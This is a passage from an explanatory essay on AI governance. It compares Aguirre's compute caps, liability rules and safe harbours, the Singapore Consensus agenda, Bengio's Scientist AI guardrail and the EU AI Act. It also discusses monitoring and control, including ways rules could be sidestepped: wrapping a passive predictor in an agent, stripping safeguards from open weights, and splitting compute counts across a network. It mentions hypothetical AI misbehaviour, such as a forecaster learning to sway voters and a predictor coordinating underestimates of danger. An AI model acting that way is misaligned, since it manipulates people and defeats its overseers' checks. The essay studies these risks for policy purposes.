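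Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would weaken with time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP could be matched five years later with about 10²⁵, so regulators would have to keep lowering the caps to prohibit the same abilities.

### Liability and safe harbours

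New regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre wants legislatures to change liability law first. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a particular company was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, he proposes *strict* liability, under which developers are responsible for the harm even if they took care. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could claim from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases would be crimes.

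A developer could qualify for a *safe harbour* from these rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used no more than a tenth of the computation cap, or that it is safe and controllable. This would give companies a reason to drop one of the three properties and to keep records that prove it.

Autonomy may be the hardest property to remove in practice, though it is the easiest to rule out on paper. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can *easily make it* act, and his safe harbour for passive systems requires them to stay passive "even under modest modification". A short program can turn a capable chatbot into an agent, so a strict reading of the definition would leave few language models in the category of intelligent, general and passive systems. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to keep very general and capable systems from becoming autonomous,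 and suggests training them to be poor at planning ahead.

### The science the rules would need

The proposed safety cases depend on measurements that mostly don't exist yet. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda that could supply some of them. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and its contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese research institutes. The agenda leaves policy aside, so it takes no position on caps or bans.

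Its definitions use the same three properties. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, narrow intelligence is that ability in one domain such as chess, and AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, which the agenda takes to imply high autonomy. Each property also corresponds to work that the agenda asks for:

- For intelligence, researchers would develop tests of dangerous capabilities and thresholds that trigger action.
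- For autonomy, they would assess the risk that people lose control, and build ways to monitor a system after release and intervene.
- For generality, they would find better ways to specify what a system should do and verify that it does it, which is harder when users can ask for almost anything.

Song and colleagues also call for ways to quantify AI risks, which they describe as an important open problem. Aguirre's top tiers require such estimates, because he defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Until researchers can produce them, tier 3 would in practice be a ban.

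### A general system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who helped to plan the Singapore agenda, wants to keep generality and intelligence and give up agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict events across all subjects without trying to change them. They want people to use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI system's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and plans to limit the last two.

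Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how the central component, the predictor, would work. It takes a statement y and some context x, and estimates the probability that y is true given x and all its training data. Two features are meant to stop it from developing goals:

- *Contextualisation* separates claims from facts. If someone posts online that a bridge is unsafe, the training data record that this person said so on that date. Whether the bridge is unsafe is a separate statement, to which the predictor assigns a probability. An ordinary language model learns to write similar posts, and may pick up the writers' motives with their words.
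- *Consequence invariance* means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If developers rewarded an election forecaster for published forecasts that came true, it could learn to make forecasts that influence voters. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data gets no such reward.

Separate software decides whether to release each answer. It compares the *log-odds* of harm with and without the answer, calculated as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of harm. Suppose that probability is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, a difference of 2.3. If the operator has set the limit for this difference at 1, the software withholds the answer.

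This check relies on the predictor's honesty, so Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Intuitively, to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, if a disaster required 20 particular mistakes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, its probability would be one in 10²⁰. Real mistakes are not independent, but the proof assumes that training does not directly favour the harmful combination. The result therefore depends on whether its assumptions about training and the rarity of dangerous predictors hold.

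By late 2026, the project had a formal argument and funding but was still developing the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) reports that Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and testing core components at scale. The safety paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It adds that LawZero is now researching such agents.

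Gwern's objections apply here too. A predictor limited to fixed data might learn more slowly than an agent that runs its own experiments, although Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that probability estimates are enough to design good experiments without an agent. A more immediate problem is that someone could ask the predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal, and then have a program carry it out. Aguirre's rules would put the predictor in tier 2 if it counts as passive, but in tier 3 if adding such a program counts as easy.

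### Three cases under Aguirre's scheme

*A coding agent* that works on its own for hours is highly autonomous, and the best ones match experts at programming. Whether it also counts as general depends on whether the regulator defines "narrow" by purpose or by ability. The product has a narrow purpose, but most coding agents run on general language models that can also do unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of safe tools. But his safe harbour covers only systems specifically trained for a fixed, limited scope, so an agent built on a general model would probably belong in tier 3. To reach tier 2, its developer would have to use a model that is narrow by ability, which is hard to make, or have a person approve each important step, which would sacrifice much of the speed customers pay for.

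A protein language model is strong only in intelligence, at most, so it belongs in tier 1 and carries no duties before training. In a footnote, Aguirre suggests a higher tier for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive. The reporting rules would not help a regulator find such a system. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 1/1,800 of the reporting threshold. Restoring the viral knowledge they had filtered out took far less compute. Aguirre also says regulators should assume that people will strip the safeguards from any widely available model, which would count against publishing the weights of a model like this.

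A network of narrow agents might consist entirely of tier 1 and tier 2 systems and still be highly general and capable. Aguirre welcomes such combinations if people can control them, and cites Drexler's AI services as a model. A company that assembled such a network would be responsible for the whole system, and joint liability would help a victim who couldn't tell which agent had failed. But if a network formed without a designer, nobody would be responsible for writing its safety case, and the maker of each agent could claim the safe harbour for narrow systems.

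The computing caps do apply to combinations, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every model involved. Fifty agents built on 50 different models the size of GPT-4 would together reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 50 agents built on one such model would stay far below it because that model's training counts only once, even though they might be just as dangerous. The count also restarts wherever a person significantly changes what the next system receives, so a network with people in the middle could divide its total into smaller counts.

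The speed cap also restricts some models much more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 of them to work together. But he estimates that o3, which reasons at length, needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve certain puzzles as fast as a person, so the cap would allow only about one copy of it to run at that speed.

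### The EU's different line

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most systems by their use rather than by how general or autonomous they are. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before selling it.

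Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would require reports. The developer of such a model must also test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. Developers don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

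El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine object that these rules are stricter on some specialised systems than on general ones. They are right in some cases. For example, a small program that ranks CVs must meet the full high-risk requirements, while a general model below the threshold, which could rank the same CVs, mainly needs paperwork. But the stricter duties depend on how a system is used. A CV-ranking product built on a general model is also high-risk, and a company that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

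Specialisation can reduce a system's regulatory burden under the Act. Most single-purpose tools, such as spam filters, fall outside the high-risk list. Within the listed fields, the Act exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications, unless they profile people. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products can check their own compliance. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is the same for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

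The timetable has also favoured specialised systems. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, a year after those for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties by up to 16 months.

The Act's bigger gap concerns dangers that don't come from a listed use. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which could include a protein model that predicts how viruses mutate. Aguirre complains that the Act also doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk or stop companies from developing it. The developer of a coding agent's underlying model has the general-purpose duties, but autonomy alone does not make the agent high-risk.
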